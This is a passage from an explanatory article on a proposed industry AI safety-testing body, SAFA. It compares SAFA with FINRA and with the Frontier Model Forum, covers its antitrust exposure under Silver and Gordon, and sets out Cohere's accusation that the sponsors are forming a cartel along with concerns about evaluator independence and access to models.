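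The Forum is also too small to test the most capable models, which requires a great deal of computing power and scarce experts. Its annual revenue is only about $3 million. Hassabis wrote that his proposed body would need "substantial" funding, probably mostly from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies could have given the Forum more money instead, but they would also have had to change its role, because it has never publicly disciplined a member.

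A new body might also help the companies put off legislation, as the American Petroleum Institute's promise of a standard once delayed offshore safety rules. There is no evidence that SAFA's sponsors have asked for such a delay, and they first sought more federal involvement. But a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public worry, without necessarily solving the problem.

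### What FINRA has

Most firms that deal in securities with the American public must by law belong to FINRA, so a broker it expels loses that business. An AI developer can stay out of the Forum or SAFA and keep selling its models. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, while neither AI body has a public overseer.

The SEC's oversight also matters for competition law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms, without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange could be liable under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), brokers had agreed to fix their commissions, which would normally be illegal price-fixing.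 The Court held that the arrangement was immune from antitrust law because the SEC actively supervised the rates.

A SAFA without federal oversight would therefore have less legal protection than the version the companies first wanted. If it told its members not to supply a developer with computing power as a punishment, it would be in much the same legal position as the exchange in *Silver*. Expelling a member would be legally safer as long as companies could do business without belonging, but members would then have less to lose from expulsion and so less reason to obey.

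### The charge of a cartel

The sharpest objection has come from Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

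Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer, since Cohere competes with all three of SAFA's sponsors. A testing body also isn't a cartel in the usual sense, because it doesn't fix prices or limit what companies produce. If SAFA evaluated only the most capable models, it might never examine one of Cohere's. But the sponsors would choose the capability threshold and could later lower it to include a rival's models.

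SAFA could also exclude competitors unintentionally. If banks and hospitals began to buy only models approved by a SAFA-accredited auditor, a developer without that approval would lose customers even though nobody had banned its models. Hydrolevel and Indian Head lost sales in a similar way. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models.

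The Council on Foreign Relations article, published before the federal plan stalled, raises a different objection. Its authors, who include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, compare companies paying for their own evaluation to banks and other issuers paying credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds. Those agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA reduces the problem by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board, although public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

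One recommendation is that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through an engineering body such as the benchmark consortium MLCommons, but not for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This is probably the most practical answer to the charge of bias, because Hassabis's argument for industry money is strongest where testing needs expensive computers and scarce experts. Writing a definition costs much less, so a foundation or government could afford it.

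The article also warns that evaluators now see models only when a company lets them, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. Even an evaluator with complete financial independence could miss a danger if the company withheld the relevant model. SAFA could make access a condition of membership, but members could leave, and the condition would not bind developers that never joined.

The sponsors don't seem to have answered Gomez directly. Their public statements offer a partial reply, since the sponsors asked for government involvement before planning to proceed without it. Hassabis wanted the reviews to become compulsory, and Altman called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council on 23 September. But these statements leave open whether Cohere could help set SAFA's threshold, and where it could appeal if SAFA's standards shut it out.
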